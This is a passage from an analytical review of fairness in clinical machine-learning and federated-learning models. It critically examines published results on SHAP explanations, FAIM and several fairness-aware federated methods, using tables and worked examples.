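The intensive-care results are not convincing evidence that the models became fairer. A gap of 99 points means the original model gave a positive prediction to nearly everyone of one gender and almost no one of the other, and the corrected models still had gaps of 80 to 89 points. The paper does not say what outcomes the models predict, and few diagnoses or treatments divide men and women so completely. It also gives no true positive rates by gender, so readers cannot tell whether the corrected models miss fewer ill women or men than the original did. The Theil index fell from thousands to below 1, but a model can lower it by giving everyone similar scores, whether ill or healthy.

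SHAP does not appear in the objective. Goswami and colleagues calculated SHAP values before and after training and found that the contributions of inputs such as age, triage score and maximum heart rate became more alike for men and women. These values describe the penalty's effect, and training without calculating them would have produced the same model.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

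Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and some of them have smaller gaps. Fairness-aware interpretable modelling (FAIM), the method Liu and colleagues developed for the admission data, searches for those. It starts with the best-fitting model f* and keeps any model f that satisfies

expected loss of f ≤ (1 + ε) × expected loss of f*

where ε is a small number, often 0.05. In practice, the researchers varied the coefficients of a logistic regression at random, with and without race and sex, and kept versions whose AUC was close to the best. They ranked these by an index that combines three measures of error-rate gaps. Clinicians can inspect the top models on an interactive chart and choose one.

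The table compares the result with those of simpler methods, using the hospitals' past admission decisions as the correct answers. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published true positive and true negative rates.

| Method | Boston: gap (points) | Boston: balanced accuracy | Singapore: gap (points) | Singapore: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 72% | 29.9 | 73% |
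| Race and sex deleted | 15.9 | 72% | 25.2 | 73% |
| FAIM | 14.7 | 72% | 23.4 | 73% |
| Fairness penalty (Fair-GLM) | 15.1 | 72% | 26.0 | 73% |
| Fairness constraint (reductions) | 3.7 | 71% | 3.6 | 66% |

Deleting race and sex accounted for 93% of FAIM's improvement in Boston and 72% in Singapore. The ordinary penalty came within half a point of FAIM in Boston and did slightly worse in Singapore. At both hospitals, the researchers kept the model that the index ranked first, so clinical judgement supported the choice but did not change it. SHAP, applied afterwards, showed that the Boston model relied less on patients' pain scores, which the researchers suspect are biased by sex. A hospital could then check how staff record women's pain.

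Ning, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability*, cite FAIM, which they helped develop, as proof that fairness need not reduce accuracy. FAIM did close part of the gap without reducing accuracy, but most of the gap in Singapore remained. The reductions method, which trains a model under a limit on the gap, closed far more. Liu and colleagues object that it damaged performance, since the AUC in Boston fell from 0.790 to 0.706. However, this method outputs only yes or no, and the AUC of a yes-or-no output is its balanced accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, performance in Boston fell by about one point. The objection does hold in Singapore, where the true positive rate fell from 71% to 54%.

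### When the fix changes the explanation

Clinicians may accept a model because its explanation makes sense to them. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether such explanations change when a model is made fairer. They trained four kinds of model on three datasets, then retrained them with a reductions method that limited the equalized-odds gap between Black and non-Black people. The models predicted urinary infection in young children (seven inputs), reoffending (nine inputs) and major bleeding in patients on anticoagulants (210 inputs).

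The gaps fell from 29–54 points to 3–16 for urinary infection, and from 31–40 points to 3–7 for reoffending. The bleeding models started with gaps of at most 8 points. The next table shows how closely the SHAP ranking of inputs after the fix matched the ranking before it, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Urinary infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
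| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven inputs, a value of 0.96 means that two adjacent inputs swapped places in the ranking. A value of 0.61 could mean that the most important input dropped to fifth and the last two swapped. The infection network's ranking also changed more for Black children (0.57) than for others (0.75).

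Some of this reordering may be unrelated to fairness, since retraining alone can change the ranking of correlated inputs. The study's significance tests do not rule this out, because they only check whether the two rankings are related at all, and with seven inputs even similar rankings may not show a significant relationship. The bleeding results also deserve less weight. Three of the four models found at least 97% of bleeds with almost no false alarms, which is suspiciously good for predicting an event up to a year ahead.

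The infection network's drop in true positive rate, from 53% to about 1%, was a bigger problem than the change in its explanation. The network narrowed the gap between the groups by missing nearly every infected child in both. A ranking of inputs shows only their relative importance, so it cannot reveal this failure. A clinician who had approved the old network would have to assess the new one from the beginning, starting with how many infections it finds. With logistic regression, she could keep most of what she had learned about the inputs but would still need to check the error rates, since accuracy on the infection data fell from 73% to 64%.

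## What ordinary federated training does to fairness

The case for federation starts from three premises: a group gets worse predictions because a hospital has too few patients from that group, other hospitals have more of them, and averaging passes on the benefit without spreading bias. Ordinary federated training has no fairness goal and minimises the average error over all patients, so any improvement for a small group has to come from the extra data.

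### Federated averaging

Suppose site k has nₖ patients and all the sites together have n. Let Fₖ(w) be the average prediction error at site k for a model with parameters w. Federated training looks for the parameters that minimise

F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w)

Federated averaging does this in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters, w(t), to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records, often for several passes, and returns new parameters, wₖ(t+1).
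3. The server averages them: w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ(t+1).

Each of the n patients accounts for 1/n of the objective, as in pooled training. If every site took a single training step on all its records before each averaging, federated and pooled training would give the same model. In practice, sites take many steps per round to reduce communication, so each site's parameters drift towards whatever suits its own patients. The average of these models may differ from the model pooled training would find.

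Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, measured how much drift worsens models that predict death in hospital. Across 49 American hospitals, none with more than 5.5% of the hospital stays, federated averaging reached an AUC of 0.813, against 0.817 for pooled training. They then treated 12 care units of one Boston hospital as sites. The emergency department had 79% of the stays, and the gap widened, with federated averaging at 0.874 and pooled training at 0.886. The shared model peaked after about seven of the 50 rounds and then got worse. SCAFFOLD, a variant that corrects each site's training for its estimated drift, matched pooled training in both cases.

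### More data with the same imbalance

Suppose site A has 9,000 patients, 450 of them from a minority group, and site B has 1,000 patients, 600 of them from that group. Suppose also that 30% of minority patients and 10% of the others have a disease, and that the model gives every patient the same risk.

| | Site A alone | Site B alone | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
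| Minority patients | 450 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Minority share of the training weight | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Risk the model predicts | 11% | 22% | 12.1% |
| Underestimate for minority patients (points) | 19 | 8 | 17.9 |

Joining the federation more than doubles the number of minority patients used to train A's model, from 450 to 1,050. But those patients still account for only 10.5% of the training weight, as they would in pooled training, and the model underestimates their risk almost as badly as before. Joining harms B's minority patients by more than doubling the underestimate of their risk. Minority patients made up most of B's own training data, but they make up only about a tenth of the federation's.

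The extra records would help a model that could tell the groups apart, or one whose inputs meant the same thing in both. Such a model could estimate the minority group's 30% risk without the majority pulling the estimate down, so its error would come mainly from chance. The standard error of that estimate is 2.2 percentage points with 450 patients and 1.4 with 1,050. Federation therefore helps when a group's predictions are poor because its data are scarce, but it does not correct the imbalance that makes a model fit the majority first.

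### An experiment with 51 sites

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, compared local-only, pooled and federated training on American census data. The 51 sites were the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Each had 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing, so none could dominate the federated average through its size. Small neural networks predicted whether a person had public health coverage, had a job, or earned over $50,000.

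The table shows the equalized-odds gap on a scale from 0 to 1, measured at each site and averaged over all of them.

| Prediction and groups compared | Local-only | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Public health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
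| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |

Federated training raised average accuracy on all three tasks, by between 2.6 and 6.4 percentage points. For health coverage and employment, it also narrowed every gap, about as much as pooling the data did, but for income, the gap by sex widened by more than a third. The gaps by race are large in every column partly because they compare the two most different of nine racial groups, and some of those groups will have had only a few people in a state's test set.

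The states had similar proportions of each group in the health and employment data but different proportions in the income data, which may be why income behaved differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because federated training produced a larger gap even when the sites were alike. Chang and Shokri also divided photographs of celebrities at random among sites and trained models to judge whether a person was young. The gap by sex was 0.219 with local-only training, 0.222 with pooled training and 0.264 with federated training.

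Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm adds bias beyond what is in the data. For income, more than half of the increase in bias by sex (0.031 of 0.052) also appeared with pooled training, so the algorithm can explain only the rest. Even that is uncertain, because the pooled figure had a standard deviation of 0.030 over five runs. The demographic parity gap, which varied much less between runs, is better evidence. It was 0.167 with local-only training, 0.203 with pooled training and 0.217 with federated training.

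Four other federated algorithms gave nearly the same income gap by sex as federated averaging (0.199 to 0.203). SCAFFOLD cut the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy fell to 69.5%, below the local models' 73.8%. A model that has learned little can have a small gap because it hardly distinguishes between people. Chang and Shokri ran SCAFFOLD with the same learning rate (the size of each training step) as federated averaging, which may have caused its low accuracy. Tertulino and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD works well only with a learning rate chosen for it, and the best value differed a hundredfold between their two databases.

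### Who gains, who loses and why

In the income task, almost every site gained accuracy, but most ended up with a larger gap between men and women than when they trained alone. Sites tended to receive a fairer model if their own had a large gap and a less fair one if their own had a small gap.

Part of this pattern would appear even if no site's bias spread, because every site receives the same model. If that model has a gap of about 0.2 everywhere, a site that started at 0.3 improves and a site that started at 0.1 gets worse. Chang and Shokri's second test is more convincing evidence that bias spreads. In each round, they left one site's update out of the average and measured how the gap changed at every other site. Leaving out the most biased sites reduced the gaps elsewhere, and leaving out the least biased sites increased them. The harm from the most biased sites kept accumulating throughout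 training. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) likewise reports that one participant's bias can spread to others whose own data are not biased, and suggests the averaging step as a possible route.

The researchers traced the bias to the part of the network that takes a person's sex as input. Attributions from integrated gradients showed that sex influenced the income predictions more than any other input, and in opposite directions for men and women. Pooled training gradually reduced this influence, while in federated training it barely changed after 100 rounds. Local training at the most biased site enlarged the parameters that multiply the sex input, and local training at the least biased site shrank them. Averaging then spread the enlarged values to all sites.

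There are 104 of those parameters out of 1,792, or about 6%. Chang and Shokri multiplied them by different factors in the finished model and changed nothing else.

| Change to the 104 parameters | Equalized-odds gap by sex | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.05 | 77.9% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.96 | 67% |

Rescaling other parameters in the same layer had little effect on the gap, so the choice of these 104 matters. Multiplying them by 0.1 is nearly equivalent to deleting sex from the inputs. This worked much better than the penalty on sex in the census experiment by Begley and colleagues, probably because nobody retrained the model afterwards, so it could not learn to use marital status in place of sex.

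A hospital could rarely use this repair because it requires an input that records the person's sex and a known set of parameters that process that input. A chest X-ray model has neither, and Chang and Shokri leave models that rely on proxies to future work. Their main data are also not clinical records. Even the health task predicts who has public insurance coverage, so a gap in its results does not measure a gap in missed diagnoses.

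### Clinical comparisons by patient group

Chang and Shokri also ran a smaller test on photographs of skin lesions from four centres, with 1,500 training images from each. They measured the difference in diagnostic accuracy between the sexes. Averaged over the centres, this gap was 2.9 percentage points with local-only training, 4.0 with pooled training and 7.5 with federated training. But average accuracy also fell, from 78% with local-only training to 67% with federated training, and the results varied widely between runs. No centre would have had reason to adopt the federated model, so its gap is weak evidence about the effect of federated training on fairness when it produces a useful model.

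Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance*, made the most direct clinical comparison. They used a North American registry of 7,425 patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, and predicted how well their brains recovered. The researchers created four artificial sites by dividing the registry into parts that differed in age and race. The gaps below are the largest differences between groups defined by race and sex together, in percentage points, averaged over the sites.

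| Model and measure | Local-only | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: positive predictions | 17.9 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression: false positive rate | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Logistic regression: share of positive predictions that are right | 44.6 | 42.3 | 34.8 |
| Neural network: positive predictions | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| Neural network: false positive rate | 9.9 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
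| Neural network: share of positive predictions that are right | 45.5 | 39.0 | 38.6 |

The training method changed the first two gaps by only about one or two points, far less than they varied between sites. Federation did seem to narrow the third gap, the difference between groups in how far a doctor can trust a positive prediction. Wu and colleagues do not report a gap in the true positive rate, so their results cover only half of equalized odds.

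*FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had used the same registry to compare men and women, dividing the patients by age or race into four or six sites. Federated averaging was occasionally fairer than local or pooled models, on some measures and at some sites. This is roughly what we would expect if federated averaging had no consistent effect on fairness.

Real hospitals provide a better test of whether a shortage of data is the problem. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) used records from two hospitals in Florida. The training data included 5,474 African American patients in Gainesville (14% of patients there) and 5,158 in Jacksonville (35%). With federated training, each hospital's model learned from all 10,632, almost twice as many as either hospital had alone. Their share of all patients rose to 20% for Gainesville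 and fell to 20% for Jacksonville, much as in the invented example.

The federated and pooled models had similar patterns of performance across patient groups. For most of the nine complications, performance did not differ significantly by race. The exceptions were sepsis in Gainesville and in-hospital death at both sites. Ren and colleagues compared patient groups only for the federated and pooled models, so they can't show whether federated training narrowed any gaps in the local models.

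Jacksonville, the smaller hospital with the larger share of African American patients, gained little overall. For predictions made before surgery, the best federated model had a higher AUC than Jacksonville's own model for wound complications (0.71 versus 0.68) but a lower one for long stays in intensive care (0.87 versus 0.89). The researchers suspect that Jacksonville, with 18,502 operations in its training data, already had enough. If so, the first premise was false for Jacksonville.

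They also removed Gainesville records until the two sites were the same size, which raised Jacksonville's weight from 26% to 50%. Jacksonville's performance improved slightly, with the AUC for long intensive-care stays returning to 0.89, but Gainesville's fell markedly. Discarding other patients' records is clearly a poor way to give a small site more influence.

The 49-hospital study by Tertulino and colleagues reports results by group for two federated methods, though not for local or pooled training.

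| Patients | Deaths in the test set | AUC, federated averaging | AUC, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,545 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Black | 225 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| Hispanic | 79 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 35 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Under 65 | 684 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| 65 or older | 1,311 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

The largest difference between well-represented groups is by age, and older patients made up most of the deaths. A lack of data can't explain why the model did worse for them. (Age is itself a strong predictor of death, so ranking patients within one age band is harder.)

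Correcting for drift helped White patients least. The difference was larger in the Boston care units, where AUC rose by 0.053 for Hispanic patients and 0.011 for White patients. This fits the idea that drift harms small groups more, but the Boston test sets contained only 66 Hispanic patients who died, and the gain for Asian patients was only 0.016. AUC also measures ranking within a group, so two groups can have equal AUCs while a common threshold misses more ill patients in one of them.

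*FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, reports that federated training beat local training by 1–3% on average, including in the AUCs of individual groups. The federated method was designed to be fair, so this result does not isolate the effect of ordinary averaging.

### Gains for hospitals and gains for groups

There is stronger evidence that federation helps small hospitals. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with local training, federation raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This supports the first premise when a whole hospital is short of data, especially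 if the model is flexible and needs a lot of it.

*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports gains at 24 of 25 centres from a method that adapts the model to each centre. The range of typical AUCs across regions narrowed from 0.117 to 0.065. This improves site-level fairness but does not establish fairness between patient groups, because a centre's average can rise while one group of its patients falls further behind.

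Other federations gained less. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) joined two population studies, and its main accuracy measure, similar to an AUC, rose from 0.728 to 0.739 in one and from 0.783 to 0.787 in the other. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), federated averaging came close to pooled training across three institutions but did not substantively improve on training with each institution's complete data. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, which covers 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries, gains varied substantially between sites. The paper attributes this to the sites' size and to differences between them.

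Children are a useful example because they are both a patient group and a small dataset. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (2025) combined several collections of chest X-rays. Large adult collections often did no better with federation than alone. The children's collection was the smallest, with 7,728 training images, and should have had the most to gain, but its improvement was limited. The study attributes this to how much children's X-rays differ from adults'. The second premise therefore holds only if other sites have data on the same group, or at least on similar patients.

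The best-known results of large real federations also compare hospitals or describe patients overall. EXAM trained a model at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Ren and colleagues cite its main result, that the model generalised 38% better than local models. The international glioblastoma federation's main results measure how accurately its model outlines brain tumours. Neither kind of result can show whether federation narrows a gap by race or sex.

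Attention to fairness in federated learning has grown. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* (Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2022) found 13 studies up to October 2020 in which separate institutions had actually trained a model together. Only one explicitly explored possible bias in its data and modelling. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, found that 32 of 38 studies addressed fairness, a count that includes studies that discussed it without measuring it. Half of the 38 addressed fairness between institutions. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's risks.

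### Noise added for privacy

Patient records stay at the hospital in federated learning, but the parameters can still reveal something about them. A federation can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which hides the effect of any one patient. Let gᵢ be the change that patient i's record would make to the parameters. The site limits the size of each change, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the total:

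update = [ Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + noise ] / n

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one patient's contribution, whatever the size of the patient's group, so it more easily obscures the combined effect of a small group. Clipping can also hurt a small group if the model is badly wrong for its patients, because those patients would change the parameters most and clipping therefore removes more of their influence.

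Suppose one parameter of the model trained at sites A and B matters only for minority patients. Each minority patient's data moves it by 1 in the right direction, and each site adds noise with a standard deviation of 300 (invented figures).

| Sites taking part | Combined effect of minority patients | Standard deviation of total noise | Updates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 450 | 300 | 7% |
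| A and B | 1,050 | 424 | under 1% |
| A, B and 48 sites with no minority patients | 1,050 | 2,121 | 31% |

A parameter that mattered only for A's 8,550 other patients would almost never move the wrong way. Joining B helps the minority group because the patients' effects add up faster than the noise does. Joining 48 more sites without such patients only adds noise to the parameter that matters for the minority group. Sites can avoid most of this extra noise if they combine their updates under encryption and add enough noise once for the whole federation instead of at each site.

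Clinical studies confirm that adding noise for privacy can worsen a model's performance. Tertulino and colleagues cite one study of 31 hospitals in which strong privacy guarantees were harder to achieve with federated training, and another of 314 hospitals in which privacy protection and compressed updates caused a moderate loss of accuracy. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, which trained models to outline structures in X-rays, also found that the federated versions with privacy noise performed worse. These are overall losses, so they do not show how much performance fell for small groups. A federation that adds noise should measure each group's performance with and without it, since a small drop in the average could hide a large one for a few hundred patients.

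### When every site uses the same wrong label

The averaging formula shows why federation would not have corrected the care-management algorithm, whose label was cost. Suppose every hospital trains on that label, and equally ill Black patients cost b dollars less at each site. With enough data, each local model will predict b dollars less for them. The federated model will too, because the weights add up to 1:

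Σₖ (nₖ / n) × b = b

Adding hospitals does not change b. Checking whether the sites agree would not reveal b, because they would agree closely and the model would look reliable.

If one hospital switched to a better label, such as the number of active chronic conditions converted to the same scale, it would change the shared model only in proportion to its weight. Its updates would also differ from the other hospitals', and some federated methods discard unusual updates to protect the model from faulty sites. One method that Tertulino and colleagues tested keeps only the largest cluster of similar updates, so it could exclude the one hospital with the better label.

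## Federated methods that include a fairness goal

Many newer federated methods add a fairness goal. Some change how much weight hospitals or patients get during training, some penalise unfairness in the training objective, and others adjust the model at each hospital after training. Some methods try to treat hospitals equally, while others focus on equal treatment of patient groups.

### Fairness to hospitals and fairness to patient groups

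Hospitals have good reason to want site-level fairness, because one that receives a poor model has little reason to keep taking part. But similar performance at every site does not guarantee fairness between patient groups. Suppose a model finds 90% of ill patients in group A and 50% in group B, and group B makes up 20% of the ill patients at every hospital (invented figures). Each hospital's true positive rate is then

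0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The hospitals are perfectly equal, yet the gap between the groups is 40 percentage points.

A model can also have a small fairness gap because it performs poorly for every group. Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, divided 73,669 chest X-rays unevenly among four artificial sites and trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs. One site had the smallest equalized-odds gap between men and women, at 1.3 percentage points. But the model's balanced accuracy there was 58%, little better than guessing for both sexes, compared with 89% to 96% at the other sites.

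Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, worked out when protecting the worst-served hospital also protects the worst-served group. A method that protects hospitals can only change how much weight each hospital gets. In the earlier invented example, minority patients made up 5% of site A and 60% of site B. A server that shifts weight between these sites could raise the minority's share of the training weight to 60% at most, and only by ignoring site A completely. If the minority needs more weight than that, protecting hospitals can't provide it. The limit disappears if every group has a hospital that treats only that group.

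Papadaki and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated sites and non-clinical data, including employment records and small photographs. Agnostic federated learning (AFL), which concentrates training on the site with the highest error, matched a method that protects groups, but only when each site held a single group.

Of the 38 studies in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, 22 addressed fairness between patient groups and 19 addressed fairness between sites, with some addressing both. A paper that calls its federated model fair may therefore have no results by race or sex. Only four studies considered combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists several other meanings of fairness, including rewarding sites in proportion to what they contribute. Papadaki and colleagues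 warn that such rewards could penalise the sites whose patients the model already serves worst.

### Giving fairer sites more weight

Federated averaging weights hospitals only by their number of records, but FairFed also uses a measure of fairness. In each round, every site measures the fairness gap among its own patients and sends it to the server along with its parameters. As Mukhtiar and colleagues explain, the server then gives more weight to sites whose local gap is close to the gap across the whole network. This favours typical sites, which are not necessarily the fairest.

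Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2023), in *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*, changed the rule to favour fairer sites directly. Let Fₖ be site k's unfairness score, such as the standard deviation of the true positive rates of its racial groups. The weights start in proportion to the number of records, and in each round the server calculates

new weight of site k = old weight + β × (highest score of any site − Fₖ)

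and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant β sets how much fairness counts. Suppose two sites have 90% and 10% of the patients, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, and β is 1. After one round, their weights are 82% and 18%. If the scores stayed the same, the larger site's weight would fall to 35% after ten rounds and continue towards zero.

A low score is not always a good reason to give a model more weight. A model that misses every ill patient has a true positive rate of zero for all races, so it gets a perfect score. A site with only a handful of patients from a group can't reliably measure the gap for that group. Any bias in the label, such as from using cost to stand for medical need, also biases the score.

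Poulain and colleagues combined this rule with adversarial debiasing at each site. A second classifier tries to guess the patient's race from the model's internal features, and the model learns to predict the outcome while making that guess difficult:

L = (1 − α) × outcome loss − α × race-guessing loss

They tested the method on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, predicting whether patients would die during their stay. They divided the records among five artificial sites, once at random and once unevenly. They also generated synthetic patients for two sets of five American states and predicted death within a year of a hospital visit. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of true positive rates across races, on a scale from 0 to 1.

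| Data and measure | Local-only | Federated averaging | FairFed | Fairer sites favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, uneven split: spread | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Boston, uneven split: lowest true positive rate of any race | 64.4% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| Boston, uneven split: accuracy | 74.4% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Boston, random split: spread | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
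| Five most populous states: spread | 0.184 | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Five contrasting states: spread | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

Federated averaging alone produced most of the fall in spread, before the fairness weighting was added. On the uneven Boston split, it accounted for 79% of the total fall and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The new weighting narrowed the spread a little further but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. In the other three tests, federated averaging accounted for between 62% and 83% of the fall.

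Federation helped most in the contrasting states, where groups that were rare in one state were common in another. For example, Maine had 26 Asian patients and Hawaii had 1,039. The first two premises of the case for federation predict this result, since the gap came from scarce data and other sites had the missing data.

No real hospitals took part in the experiment by Poulain and colleagues. The five Boston sites were all one hospital, so they shared the same equipment and record-keeping, and the patients in the ten states were simulated. Every arm, even local-only training, included adversarial debiasing, so the results do not show the effect of federated averaging without it. The researchers also did not train a pooled model, which would have shown how much of the gain came from having more data.

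The local-only figures are also hard to interpret because they combine the predictions of five different models. If most patients of one race attended a site with a poor model, their combined true positive rate would be low even if every model treated the races equally. Part of the fall from 0.110 to 0.049 may therefore reflect more equal performance between sites.

The difference between 0.049 and 0.033 could easily be due to chance, because some racial groups were very small. In the uneven split, three of the five sites had no Hispanic patients, and two had at most one Asian patient. There were only 336 Asian patients in total, or about 67 in each of the five rounds of testing. Assuming a tenth of them died, each round would include about seven deaths, and changing the model's prediction for one of those patients would shift the group's true positive rate by about 14 points.

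β is also hard to choose. On the random Boston split, raising it from 0 to 2.5 cut the spread from 0.051 to 0.030 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. At β = 5, both fairness and accuracy got worse, probably because the weights changed too sharply from one round to the next. Poulain and colleagues do not report results for individual sites, and they acknowledge that some may have got a worse model.

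### Protecting the worst-off group

Reweighting hospitals is imprecise because a hospital's weight applies to all its patients. FedMinMax, the method Papadaki and colleagues propose, reweights groups of patients instead. It looks for the model with the lowest error in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ [ maximum over μ of Σₐ μₐ rₐ(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, rₐ is the average error in group a, and the group weights μₐ add up to 1. Each round has four steps:

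1. The server sends every site the model and the current group weights.
2. Each site takes one training step on all its records, multiplying each patient's error by μₐ divided by the group's share of all patients.
3. Each site returns its new parameters and its average error for each group.
4. The server averages the parameters as usual and raises the weights of groups with high error.

In the example with sites A and B, minority patients are 10.5% of the total. If their group weight rises to 50%, each minority patient counts 4.8 times as much as in ordinary training, and every other patient counts 0.56 times as much. The change applies at both hospitals, so the 450 minority patients at site A also gain influence.

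Papadaki and colleagues prove that FedMinMax produces the same model as pooled training with the same goal. The proof holds only if each site takes a single training step per round, which loses the usual reduction in communication. FedMinMax combines each group's errors across sites. When the researchers instead gave every group a separate weight at each of 40 sites, the worst group's error on one set of photographs rose from 0.351 to 0.381, because each weight depended on fewer examples.

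FedMinMax makes better-served groups worse off only when that helps the worst-served one, which is an advantage over methods that force groups to be equal. But average error can hide missed diagnoses. If only 5% of a group has a disease, a model that never flags anyone in it is right 95% of the time. A hospital could avoid this by counting the ill patients of each race as a separate group, much as Papadaki and colleagues formed groups by combining race with employment status.

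Outcomes may also be harder to predict for some groups, such as the older patients in the 49-hospital study by Tertulino and colleagues, for reasons that extra weight can't address. FedMinMax might keep adding weight to such a group, helping it little while making predictions somewhat worse for others. The method assumes that records from the same group follow the same pattern at every site, which is doubtful if hospitals use different scanners or disease codes.

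Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, limit how far the weights can move. In their method, FedUFO, each group's weight grows with its error:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(c × group's error)

where c sets the speed of the change. If the weights move further from equality than a chosen radius, the server pulls them back. A small radius keeps the weights nearly equal, while a very large one allows the worst-off group to dominate. The same procedure can protect sites, patient groups or both.

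Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on records of 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19, divided among artificial sites. The models predicted death, and the researchers measured differences by race. The table includes AFL and q-FedAvg, which gives extra weight to sites with high error.

| Method | What it protects | Race gap | Lowest true positive rate of any race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
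| Local-only | Nothing | 0.300 | 12.2% | 57.5% |
| Pooled | Nothing | 0.265 | 39.9% | 66.2% |
| Federated averaging | Nothing | 0.318 | 36.1% | 62.3% |
| AFL | Sites | 0.267 | 28.5% | 59.2% |
| q-FedAvg | Sites | 0.299 | 19.4% | 58.9% |
| FairFed | Groups | 0.211 | 49.8% | 59.3% |
| Method of Poulain and colleagues | Groups | 0.174 | 47.2% | 59.2% |
| FedUFO | Groups | 0.160 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

Both methods that protect sites left the worst-served race with a lower true positive rate than federated averaging did. This is direct evidence that it matters whether a method protects sites or groups. The methods that protect groups all did better on this measure than training on the pooled data from all sites.

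The results also differ from those of Poulain and colleagues. Federated averaging tripled the lowest true positive rate but did not narrow the race gap, so most of the improvement in the gap came from the fairness goal. The FedUFO paper calls this gap "equal opportunity", which normally means a difference in true positive rates, but its printed formula compares the share of positive predictions that are correct. None of the models was very accurate, and the pooled model had no fairness goal, so the comparison can't show whether federation contributed to FedUFO's result.

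Some of Zhang and colleagues' evidence that FedUFO protects sites is very thin. They divided 1,000 records of seriously ill adults between two sites. Federated averaging was right for 68.8% of test patients at one site and 54.3% at the other, and FedUFO narrowed this 14.5-point gap to 0.9 points. But the published percentages are consistent with test sets of 125 and 35 patients, in which case the improvement at the smaller site would be from 19 correct predictions to 23. The main COVID-19 results for "attribute-level" fairness do not compare patient groups, because the attribute is whether the patient died.

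### Adding a penalty at each site

FairFML, the method that Li and colleagues tested on cardiac arrest records, leaves the averaging step alone and changes what each site trains for:

site's objective = prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty + γ × sum of squared coefficients

The penalty compares the model's scores for men and women who had the same outcome, so it is closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity. The last term discourages overfitting. To choose λ, each site raises it in steps until accuracy falls below 99.5% of the site's accuracy without the penalty. The highest value from any site is the upper limit of the range that the federation then searches together.

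The models used seven inputs, including age and heart rhythm, to predict whether patients would leave hospital with good brain function. FairFML improved four measures of the gap between the sexes by up to 65% compared with the pooled model, while the AUC fell by less than 0.02. Nearly all of this improvement came from FairFML's penalty, since ordinary federated averaging helped only occasionally. Averaging may have helped so little because every site had both men and women, so there was less of a shortage of either sex for other sites' data to fill.

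The comparison shows that the penalty works in a federation. Li and colleagues did not add it to the pooled or local models, however, so they did not test whether it also works without one. A hospital with enough patients might get much the same result by training alone with the penalty.
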